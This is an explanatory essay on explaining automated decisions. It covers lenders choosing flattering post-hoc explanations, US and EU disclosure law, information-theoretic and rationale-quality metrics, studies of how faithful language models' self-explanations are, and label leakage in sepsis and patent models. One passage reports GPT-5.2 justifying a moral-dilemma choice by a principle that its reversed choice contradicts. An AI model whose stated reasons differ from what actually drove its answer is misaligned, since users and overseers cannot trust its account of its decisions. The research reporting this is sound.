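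The defence works only while the simple model agrees with the original for similar applicants. It also supports explanations only as descriptions, because someone can understand why the model refused an applicant and still think that it should not have. Justification still depends on description, however. If the lender says that it refused someone because a low income made default likely, the statement can justify the refusal only if low income was really the reason and the applicant can understand what the lender means.

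### When the lender chooses the explanation

Scientists simplify to understand something, but a lender explaining a refusal may have other aims. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as engineers debugging their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, a refused applicant may want to contest the decision, while the lender, which writes the explanation, would prefer one that nobody can contest.

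The bank can get what it wants without lying, because it can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues identify four things the bank controls: the explanation method, the method's settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data against which some methods compare the applicant. On a standard German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations ("you would have received the loan if ...") for each person. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have quite different SHAP attributions for a patient about whom they agreed. In a simple constructed example with two population groups, changing the reference data moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

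They also trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a patient who read one would have had trouble judging whether the classifier had learned anything about cancer.

Bordt and colleagues point out that people learn to trust an expert over a long series of decisions and explanations, which gives the expert a reason to be honest. A refused applicant usually gets only one letter, which weakens Zerilli's comparison with human officials. In Bordt and colleagues' view, the worst outcome is that the letter persuades people that the decision was justified or objective when it was not.

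Bordt and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanations are of no use to an outside examiner. To check whether the bank's explanations match its model, the examiner must be able to submit test cases to the model. But an examiner who can do that can test for discrimination directly, for example by submitting two applications that differ only in marital status. This seems right for a regulator with access and time. Direct testing does not help applicants, who cannot query the model and have only the bank's account of it. For them, Bordt and colleagues would put more hope in simple models that need no separate explanation, although they know of no research on how well such models work when the parties' interests conflict. If our lender published its formula, it could no longer choose a flattering comparison.

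### What American lenders must tell applicants

Lawmakers have had to decide which of these things an applicant may demand. The American rules, set out in Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, are the most explicit, and they specifically reject a restatement of the outcome as a reason. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender's reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". It is "insufficient" to state that the decision was "based on the creditor's internal standards or policies" or that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score on the creditor's credit scoring system".

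A lender who wrote only "your score was −2 and we require 6" would therefore break the rule. Congress wanted notices to educate people. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes the legislative history, which says that applicants should no longer be "told only that they do not meet a particular creditor's standards". They should learn, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently or already had too much debt.

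The rule does not require a lender to give the reasons behind its criteria. Under the official interpretation in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". The lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name the factors it actually scored, even if an applicant cannot see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. So Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the main criteria, but not their weights, the threshold or any defence of the criteria. For our applicant, "missed payments, length of employment, income" would be enough.

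Even this short list depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of finding the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. Here the shortfalls are 5 for missed payments and 2 each for income and years in the job, the same sizes as the attributions. The lender can instead compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose those people average an income of 30,000, five years in the job and one missed payment, for a score of 6 + 5 − 5 = 6. The shortfalls are then 5 for missed payments, 3 for years in the job and 0 for income. Income is therefore a principal reason only under the first method, and the lender may use either.

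Barocas and colleagues say that a principal reason works more like a justification than a counterfactual does, because it is meant to show people what counted against them, not how to succeed next time. They are right about its purpose, since people who have been judged deserve to know the basis for the judgement. But a notice that lists principal reasons gives no support for the criteria. An applicant who reads "missed payments" knows what to dispute but has been given no reason to think that the lender weighs missed payments correctly.

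The CFPB later applied these rules to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which considers a lender whose algorithm is too complex for anyone to identify the reasons for a refusal. The bureau concluded that such a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons, and may not use the algorithm if it cannot. In a note, the bureau added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. The circular therefore required lenders to describe their reasons faithfully, but not to defend them.

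The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses vague reasons. If an algorithm rejects people because of their profession, the bureau wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects income. The circular puts accuracy about the criterion above a plausible explanation of why it matters. Under this standard, our lender could not replace "two missed payments" with "poor financial habits". The bureau added that using a factor may be illegal for other reasons, even if the lender discloses it accurately.

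Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both, among 67 documents, on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the decision is not necessarily final. The withdrawal notice did not dispute the documents' content, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The circulars were statements of policy that created no duties of their own. Withdrawing them did not change Regulation B or its official interpretation, so a lender who tells applicants only that their score was too low still violates the regulation.

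### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers have long disagreed about what this means. Bordt and colleagues quote official guidance that tells companies to find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". This wording leaves open the most important question, whether companies must defend their criteria or only report them, because a "rationale" could be a defence of the criteria. Bordt and colleagues also report a broad consensus that the regulation requires automated decisions to be justifiable, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the letter explaining a decision must justify it.

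On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that a customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after the assessment. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

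The ruling goes further than Regulation B by requiring the criteria in a form that people can use. Listing only "missed payments" would probably fall short, because it leaves out how the lender used the number. "Each missed payment lowers your score by five points, and with none you would have been approved" would come much closer. The Court linked the right to people's ability to contest a decision, but it did not order companies to show that their principles are sound. Our applicant could learn exactly how the lender treats missed payments and would still have to find evidence against that treatment on their own.

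Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. Lawmakers added it after the draft that Bordt and colleagues examined in 2022, which contained no general duty to explain decisions. The right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and rest on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The affected person can ask the organization that used the system to explain the system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score.

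Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for some systems, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether a refused applicant can use it before December 2027. Once it applies, a loan officer who relied on our model would have to say what decided the matter, whether the score of −2 or something else, and would presumably have to name the missed payments as a main element. The article's wording does not require the officer to explain why missed payments should count so heavily.

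## How much information a restated criterion adds

A lender's letter that names missed payments, income and length of employment gives the applicant information about the lender's model, though the applicant may take it as information about whether they would have repaid. Information theory can measure these two kinds of information separately, in bits. One bit is the amount someone learns on finding out which of two equally likely answers is true.

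### What an ideal reader learns

Let Y be what the lender wants to know, whether the applicant would repay. Let X be the applicant's features, f the model and Z the explanation. Imagine a reader who already has X and f and can do any calculation instantly. Bayes' rule has already shown that the attributions leave the estimated chance of default unchanged for someone who knows the features, the averages and the weights. The general form of that result is

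P(Y | X, f, Z) = P(Y | X, f)

Occlusion, integrated gradients and exact SHAP compute the explanation Z from the applicant's data X and the model f by a fixed procedure, so a reader who has X and f could produce the same list. LIME draws random variants of X, so two runs can give slightly different lists, but the draws do not depend on whether the applicant would repay (Y). Y and Z are therefore conditionally independent given X and f, and the explanation gives this reader 0 bits of information about repayment.

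Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar result by asking what information is worth to someone who has to make a decision. They imagine a perfectly rational person who knows how often each outcome goes with each set of facts and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. With a signal V, that person can expect to earn

R(V) = average over v of [ max over actions a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

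where s is the true state of the world and u(a, s) is the payoff. The value of the signal is R(V) minus what the same person would earn without it.

In the month-long loan trial, each repaid loan earns $100 and each default loses $1,000. Lending to all 1,000 applicants would lose $10,000, so someone who knew nothing about individual applicants would do best to refuse everyone and earn nothing. Someone who knew only which applicants the model would reject could lend to the other 850 and make $41,000. The model's decisions are therefore worth $41 per applicant. Someone who also knew every applicant's features, and how often people with those features default, might do better.

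The attributions would add nothing to that. Guo and colleagues prove that, whatever the payoffs,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's prediction. They use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell: if one signal can be produced from another without looking at the state of the world, it cannot be worth more than the original. Economists call the processed signal a garbling, even when it is perfectly legible.

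The prediction is also useless to the ideal reader, who already knows the default rate for every combination of features. Real people don't know all these rates, so the theorem does not imply that explanations are useless to them. The theorem also covers only explanations that someone could compute from the features and the prediction. It would not apply to a letter reporting that 40% of borrowers who scored below 6 defaulted, because that figure would come from repayment records.

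### Readers with less time or less knowledge

Anyone who expects an explanation to improve decisions is assuming that people do not already make full use of the information they have. This is usually a safe assumption. Guo and colleagues describe several ways people fall short, and an explanation has a different effect in each case.

A loan officer with ten minutes and a 60-page file may miss the page that records the late payments. If the explanation lists late payments with an attribution of −5, the officer can go back and look for them. The information was already in the file, but the list made it easier to find. Another officer may have read the whole file and still be deciding badly, perhaps because it is late in the day. This officer can compare the attributions with their own view of what predicts default, and rely on the score more when the two agree.

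Other people have no idea how the features relate to repayment or how often the model is right. Guo and colleagues conclude that these people have no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. They would need direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. A refused applicant is often close to this position. They know their own finances better than the lender does, but not how often other people with two missed payments default. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often leave estimates of a model's uncertainty out of explainable AI.

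Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that counted most for the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. The attributions may have helped mainly by changing how people read. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The reanalysis suggests that the results differed because people were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own and so had more to gain, whereas the explanations of product reviews contained almost nothing that people had not already used.

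### One bit about the model

The refused applicant cannot inspect the lender's model, so the attributions can tell them something about it. Suppose they know that the lender uses one of two models and think each equally likely. Model A is the familiar one. Model B calculates

3 × income + 1 × years in job − 1 × missed payments

and has a pass mark of 12. Our applicant scores 9 + 2 − 2 = 9, so model B refuses them too. The average applicant scores 12 + 4 − 1 = 15.

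| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's score | −2 | 9 |
| Pass mark | 6 | 12 |
| Attribution to income | −2 | −3 |
| Attribution to years in job | −2 | −2 |
| Attribution to missed payments | −5 | −1 |

Uncertainty about which model is in use, measured in bits, is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

With two models at probability ½ each, H is 1. The sentence "Your score was too low" is true under both models, so the probabilities and H don't change, and the applicant gains 0 bits. Only model A produces the list −2, −2, −5, so an applicant who reads it knows that the lender uses model A. H falls to 0, and the applicant gains 1 bit.

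That bit has practical value. Under model A, clearing both missed payments would bring the score to 8 and get the loan approved, while raising the applicant's income to 40,000 would not. Under model B, clearing the missed payments would bring the score to 11, one point short, while raising the income to 40,000 would bring it to exactly 12 and get the loan approved. An applicant who read only "Your score was too low" would not know which to work on.

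Neither letter shows that the refusal was right, since the applicant's finances are the same under either model.

The attributions could support the refusal in one way. Suppose the applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that missed payments are a strong sign of default. They also believe that the lender tested both models on repayment records, and that after such a test it would choose model A nine times in ten if missed payments are a strong sign, and one time in ten if they are not. Learning that the lender uses model A then raises the 50% to 90%, a gain of about 0.53 bits. But all of this gain depends on the applicant's belief about the testing. If they believed the lender had picked a model by tossing a coin, the same attributions would leave the figure at 50%. A lender that wants its letter to support the decision would do better to describe the test.

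The number of bits does not measure how well anyone understands the model. A letter stamped "Model A" would also provide 1 bit, and so would one that gave the score as −2. The count also depends on which alternatives the reader has in mind. If a third model had the lender's weights but a pass mark of 0, it would refuse our applicant with the same three attributions, and the reader could not use the list to tell it apart from model A.

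### Simulatability and the problem of leaked answers

The amount of information is easy to calculate with two models and one applicant, but harder to calculate for a paragraph of English. Researchers who study rationales, the explanations that language models write, have tried several ways of measuring it.

Most of them start from simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. The evaluator asks a person, or more often a second model, to predict the output from the input alone and then from the input and the rationale together. The score is the difference in accuracy:

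accuracy with rationale − accuracy without rationale

A rationale can raise accuracy just by containing the answer. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) give the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", whose answer is "refrigerator". The sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" lets anyone predict that answer but gives no reason for it. *REV* calls such a sentence a vacuous rationale because it only combines the input and the answer. A rationale that mentioned how cold slows decay would add information. "We refused your application because your score was too low" is vacuous in the same way.

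In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed a correction called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). A second model learns to predict the first model's answers. If it can predict an answer from the rationale alone, the rationale leaks that answer. The evaluator measures how much the rationales improve the second model's accuracy, separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales, and averages the two figures. Suppose 80 rationales in 100 leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 raise it by 10. A plain average would be 26 points, but LAS gives the two groups equal weight and comes to 20. A related score by Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues, rationale quality (RQ), measures the gain in predicting the correct answer instead of the model's answer, and does not adjust for leaks.

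### REV and its vacuous baseline

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure only what a rationale adds to a vacuous one. For an input x, an answer y and a rationale r, they first build a vacuous rationale b from x and y. They then train two evaluators. One, g′, has to produce the answer from b, and the other, g, from r and b together. The score compares the probabilities that the two give to the answer:

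REV(x, y, r) = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

If g′ assigns "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5 and g assigns it 0.8, the score in base 2 is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. A rationale that only repeats b leaves both probabilities at 0.5 and scores 0. One that points to a different answer and lowers g's probability to 0.25 scores −1. A rationale can still help even though b contains the answer, because g′ receives only that sentence and has to predict which of its words answers the question.

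They compared the three scores on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with five possible answers each and explanations written by people. Human explanations scored highest on all three. Vacuous rationales scored low on REV but quite high on LAS and RQ. The low REV score follows from how REV is defined, so it does little to test REV. The high LAS and RQ scores are more informative, because LAS was designed to deal with leaks.

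Human ratings provide a better test of these metrics. Crowdworkers judged rationales for 230 ECQA questions, written by people or generated by a language model in three ways. REV ranked the four sources in the same order as the workers did, while LAS and RQ swapped two of them. The workers did not rate vacuous rationales, because Chen and colleagues had already trained them to recognize such rationales.

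People write vacuous rationales too. The human explanations in e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, averaged 0.08 on REV, compared with 0.79 for those in ECQA. Most of the e-SNLI explanations followed a template such as "A implies B", which restates the answer.

REV does not measure whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to rationales that two language models wrote before answering commonsense questions. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, yet their average REV scores were similar, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA. Each model's scores were also distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. Both models' rationales added new information in support of the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

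### What RORA corrects

REV has difficulty when the vacuous rationale fully reveals the answer, which easily happens with true-or-false questions. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" settles the answer to "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?", so g′ already gives that answer a probability near 1, and a good explanation can barely improve the prediction. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this by making the evaluator ignore the parts of a rationale that leak the answer.

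RORA first trains a small, simple model to guess the answer from the rationale alone. Such a model is likely to rely on shortcuts, so RORA uses integrated gradients to find the words that influence it most, and treats those words as leaking the answer. A second model then rewrites them to suit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the correct answer on record stays the same. RORA then trains an evaluator on all the versions together, with a penalty if it does better on one version than another. The leaking words no longer indicate the correct answer, so the evaluator has to use the rest of the rationale. The RORA score is the difference between this evaluator's log-probability for the correct answer and that of a model that sees only the question.

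To test it, Jiang and colleagues scored four kinds of rationale for true-or-false questions from the StrategyQA dataset. The human explanation of the Chuck Norris answer, for example, notes that he is a person and that people can ride horses. The four scores use different scales, so the numbers can only be compared within a column.

| Rationale | LAS | RQ | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 0.024 | 0.138 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
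| Human explanation plus "The answer is True" | undefined | 0.406 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.131 | 0.376 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" only | undefined | 0.406 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Stating the answer should not make an explanation better, and only RORA gives the first two rows nearly equal scores, well above the other two. Under REV, the bare statement of the answer scores higher than the human explanation. LAS is undefined when every rationale leaks the answer, because it averages over leaking and non-leaking rationales and the second group is empty. On ECQA, REV also scored the human explanations well above the vacuous ones (0.284 against 0.013), but LAS scored them lower (0.365 against 0.425).

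Jiang and colleagues also asked people to rate rationales that four language models had written for the StrategyQA questions. RORA's scores for individual rationales had a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV's. RORA's correlation is modest, and RORA does not check whether a rationale is true.

Length may also distort scores of this kind. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compared seven datasets and found a correlation of 0.895 between the average length of the rationales and how much information about the answer a model could extract from them. Longer rationales may contain more reasons, and seven datasets are few, but evaluators should consider length when comparing a short explanation with a long one.

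REV and RORA are good at detecting rationales that restate the outcome, but they would probably give a positive score to one that restates the criterion. For example, "We take off five points for each missed payment, and you missed two" adds information beyond the input and the decision, and an evaluator could use it to predict the refusal. Both measures score how well a rationale supports the answer, whether or not anything supports the rule it cites.

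### Measurements on newer language models

More recent studies mostly avoid the leak by testing the predictor on a different case. The predictor already knows the original input and the model's answer to it, and has to predict how the model would answer a similar question. A vacuous rationale then gives the predictor no new information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether the patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real patient from the same dataset who differed in one or two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

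(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for GPT-5.2 from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were therefore informative about how the models decide, but between 6% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

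It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning the model's own criteria. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. The differences were statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues take them as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Even so, a model that could see only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of that benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict far too many changed answers when they had no explanation.

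Better predictors also gained less from explanations, as one would expect if an ideal reader gains nothing. In the same study, explanations added 11.9 points to the accuracy of the weakest predictor and 4.8 to that of the strongest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern on variations of the StrategyQA questions, with explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. A weaker judge gained about 30 points and a stronger one about 15. In a smaller version of the test, people also predicted better with explanations.

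Other kinds of explanation have done worse. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that turn the numbers inside a language model into readable descriptions. In one case, a model misread a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict from the conversation whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

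The conditional-independence argument did not guarantee this result, because the predictor could not see inside the model and so could have learned something from the tools' output. One reason for the failure seems to be that the output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour without connecting them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

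### How far the measures apply to attribution scores

Simulatability is easy to test for attributions too, since an evaluator can show people a list of them and ask them to predict other outputs. Mayne and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP already work on this principle, because they fit a simple model that predicts the original model's outputs near one input. In the loan example, a reader who knows the average applicant can recover every weight by dividing each attribution by the applicant's difference from the average. Missed payments have an attribution of −5 and are one above average, so each one lowers the score by five points. The reader could then predict exactly how any other applicant's score would differ from this applicant's, but not whether the lender would approve the loan, because the attributions do not include the pass mark. The list would do very well on such a test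 even if the weights were absurd.

LAS, REV and RORA are harder to transfer. They were built for text, and the evaluators in REV and RORA learn from written rationales. A deeper problem is that SHAP and integrated gradients produce attributions that always add up to the output minus a baseline. Anyone who knows that the average score is 7 can add −2, −2 and −5 to it and get the applicant's score, −2. In LAS's terms, every list leaks the prediction, so there would be no non-leaking group and the measure would be undefined. RORA handles leaks by neutralizing a few words and keeping the rest, but here the sum of all the scores is the leak, and an evaluator could not remove it without changing the attributions. Explanations that show only some features can also leak the prediction through the choice of features.

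The value-of-information approach applies unchanged to attributions. Guo and colleagues used it on the decision whether to order a biopsy for possible heart disease, based on a chest X-ray. Ordering a biopsy scored 1 if the disease was present and 0 if it was not, and not ordering one scored 0.5. An ideal decision-maker with the X-ray could expect to score about 0.12 more than one who knew only how common the disease was, an improvement of roughly a quarter. They then calculated the gain from seeing an explanation without the X-ray. LIME and SHAP attributions added less than the most similar other case did, and either kind of explanation added much less than the X-ray.

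## How important features relate to the training label

An attribution measures how much a feature moved a model's output. Researchers often conclude from it that the feature matters to the thing being predicted, such as repayment or disease. Whether this conclusion is justified depends on where the label came from, because the model was trained to match the label. If someone produced the label by applying a rule to certain measurements, and the model receives the same measurements, the model learns the rule. The attributions then describe the rule, which a reader may mistake for a discovery about borrowers or patients.

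### A label made from one of the inputs

Suppose the lender never recorded which of its 1,000 past borrowers defaulted. To create a label, an employee marks everyone with two or more missed payments as a "bad risk", which covers 200 people. A learning algorithm then trains a new model on income, years in the job and missed payments. It finds that

f(x) = 1 if missed payments ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

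matches every label. Our applicant missed two payments, so f(x) = 1. Under occlusion, replacing the two missed payments with the average of one lowers the output to 0, so missed payments get an attribution of 1. Replacing income or years in the job changes nothing, so both get 0.

The model is also 100% accurate on borrowers held back from training, because the employee labelled them by the same rule. The accuracy and the attributions would be the same whatever the borrowers had done, so they don't support the conclusion an analyst might draw, that only missed payments predict bad risk. Suppose that 60 of the 200 marked borrowers really defaulted, as did 60 of the other 800. The model is then right about repayment for 60 + 740 = 800 people, or 80%, while assuming that everybody would repay is right 88% of the time. Missed payments do carry some information here, since 30% of the marked borrowers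 defaulted and only 7.5% of the others did, but nobody could learn that from the model.

A label-defining feature is an input used to create the training label. It makes an explanation circular, but this is hard to see because the lender appears to have tested its criteria against data.

### Sepsis and the liver score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, patients have it if they have a suspected or confirmed infection and their organs are deteriorating, which in practice usually means at least two points on the SOFA scale. SOFA rates six organ systems. The liver's points depend only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. A level up to 1.2 milligrams per decilitre gives zero points, and anything above 11.9 gives four.

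In *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) cite a review in which 21 of 22 studies of machine learning for sepsis used rules of this kind to label patients. To examine the effect, they fitted generalized additive models to records of 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. These models add up one curve per feature, so each feature's contribution is visible. Without bilirubin, four other blood measurements explained 26% of the variation in the liver score, and all four contributed. With bilirubin, the model explained 100%, and the other four curves became flat. The bilirubin curve had steps at exactly the thresholds in the score's definition.

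One test for circularity has two steps. An evaluator first looks for the simplest additive model that reproduces the label almost perfectly, then adds the remaining features and checks whether their curves go flat. If the features in the first model were only strong predictors of the label, the remaining features would still contribute and their curves would not be flat.

For sepsis itself, adding "suspected infection" to the inputs raised the share explained from 6% to 98%. The test did not identify the SOFA score, although the score is half of the definition of sepsis. In these records, only 522 of 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA score below 2, so infection alone nearly determined the label. The test can therefore miss a feature that helps define the label if that feature hardly varies in the data.

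Hagmann and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 measurements, and it was 97% accurate. A network trained without bilirubin was 76% accurate. When they replaced every patient's bilirubin with the average in the first network's input, it predicted a score of zero 99.7% of the time. It was still right in 76.3% of cases, but only because about that share of the true scores were zero, so a hospital that had not measured bilirubin would have learned almost nothing from its predictions.

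The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *False perfection in machine prediction*, Hagmann and Riezler (2021) studied software that searches for earlier patents relevant to a new one. The dataset's creators counted a patent as relevant if the inventor or examiner had cited it, or if it protected the same invention in another country. A network that received these facts as inputs scored 100% on F1, a measure that combines the share of relevant patents a search finds with the share of its results that are relevant. A network trained without them scored 75.9%. When Hagmann and Riezler blanked out the citation features for the first network, its score fell to 0%.

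### Inputs that record a doctor's suspicion

An input can reveal the label without being part of the label's definition. Doctors order antibiotics for sepsis when they already suspect it, so a model given the order as an input can detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a sepsis model that many American hospitals use, made by the software company Epic. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

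Across 77,582 hospital stays, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.87 when the evaluation included every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when the evaluation included only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluation also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, it fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

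Earlier predictions are also based on less data, so the orders may not explain all of the last drop. To check, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 over the same step, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the drop in Epic's model would therefore probably have happened anyway.

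Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated the test on the second version of Epic's model, which hospitals train on their own patients. Over 198,494 visits, its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and leaving out predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics did not lower it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dutta and colleagues already dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic and counted only scores from before onset, so this step can have removed very few predictions. A lactic acid test is not part of that definition, and leaving out predictions made after the first order for one lowered the AUROC to 0.75, which is still far better than the first version's. A second measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, rose when these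 predictions were left out, so the filter may also have changed which patients were compared.

The label can also change after doctors would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that raised the alarm exactly when the label changed would therefore be hours late by the clinicians' average judgment.

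Hospital staff complete some records only after the outcome. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only diagnostic billing codes from 422,534 admissions to predict deaths in hospital, and reached an AUROC of 0.976. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalize these codes after discharge, so doctors could not have used them to predict a patient's death.

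One of the models also gave high importance to a superficial injury of the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors note such minor conditions when a patient is stable. Someone who saw only the attribution might have looked for a link between eye injuries and survival. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within a single admission from two versions of this database, 37 used the codes as inputs, although the documentation for both versions warns against it.

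### Incorporation bias and double dipping

A closely related problem in evaluating diagnostic tests is incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps determine the diagnosis it is judged against. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. Surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it will seem more accurate than it is. Incorporation bias is common. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood test for sepsis in newborns. In 10 of them, the comparison test was also part of the reference diagnosis, which gave the comparison test an unfair advantage.

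Neuroscientists have a related problem called circular analysis or double dipping, which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that it means using the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Suppose that 1,000 brain regions show only random variation during a task. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will appear to respond. If a researcher tests those 50 again on the same scans, all 50 will pass. On new scans, only two or three would. A study of memory, *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, avoided the problem by looking for connections across the whole brain instead of only between the most active regions.

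New data exposes double dipping but not a label-defining feature, because bilirubin will match the liver score in every new patient as long as hospitals calculate the score in the same way. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) makes a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise, whose results do not replicate, and circular analyses of knowledge, which present known facts as new findings. Rubinov estimates that circular analyses of knowledge have affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade, and recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark that contains everything important already known. For the liver score, the benchmark would be the published thresholds, which no network could beat.

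### Important features that are unrelated to the label

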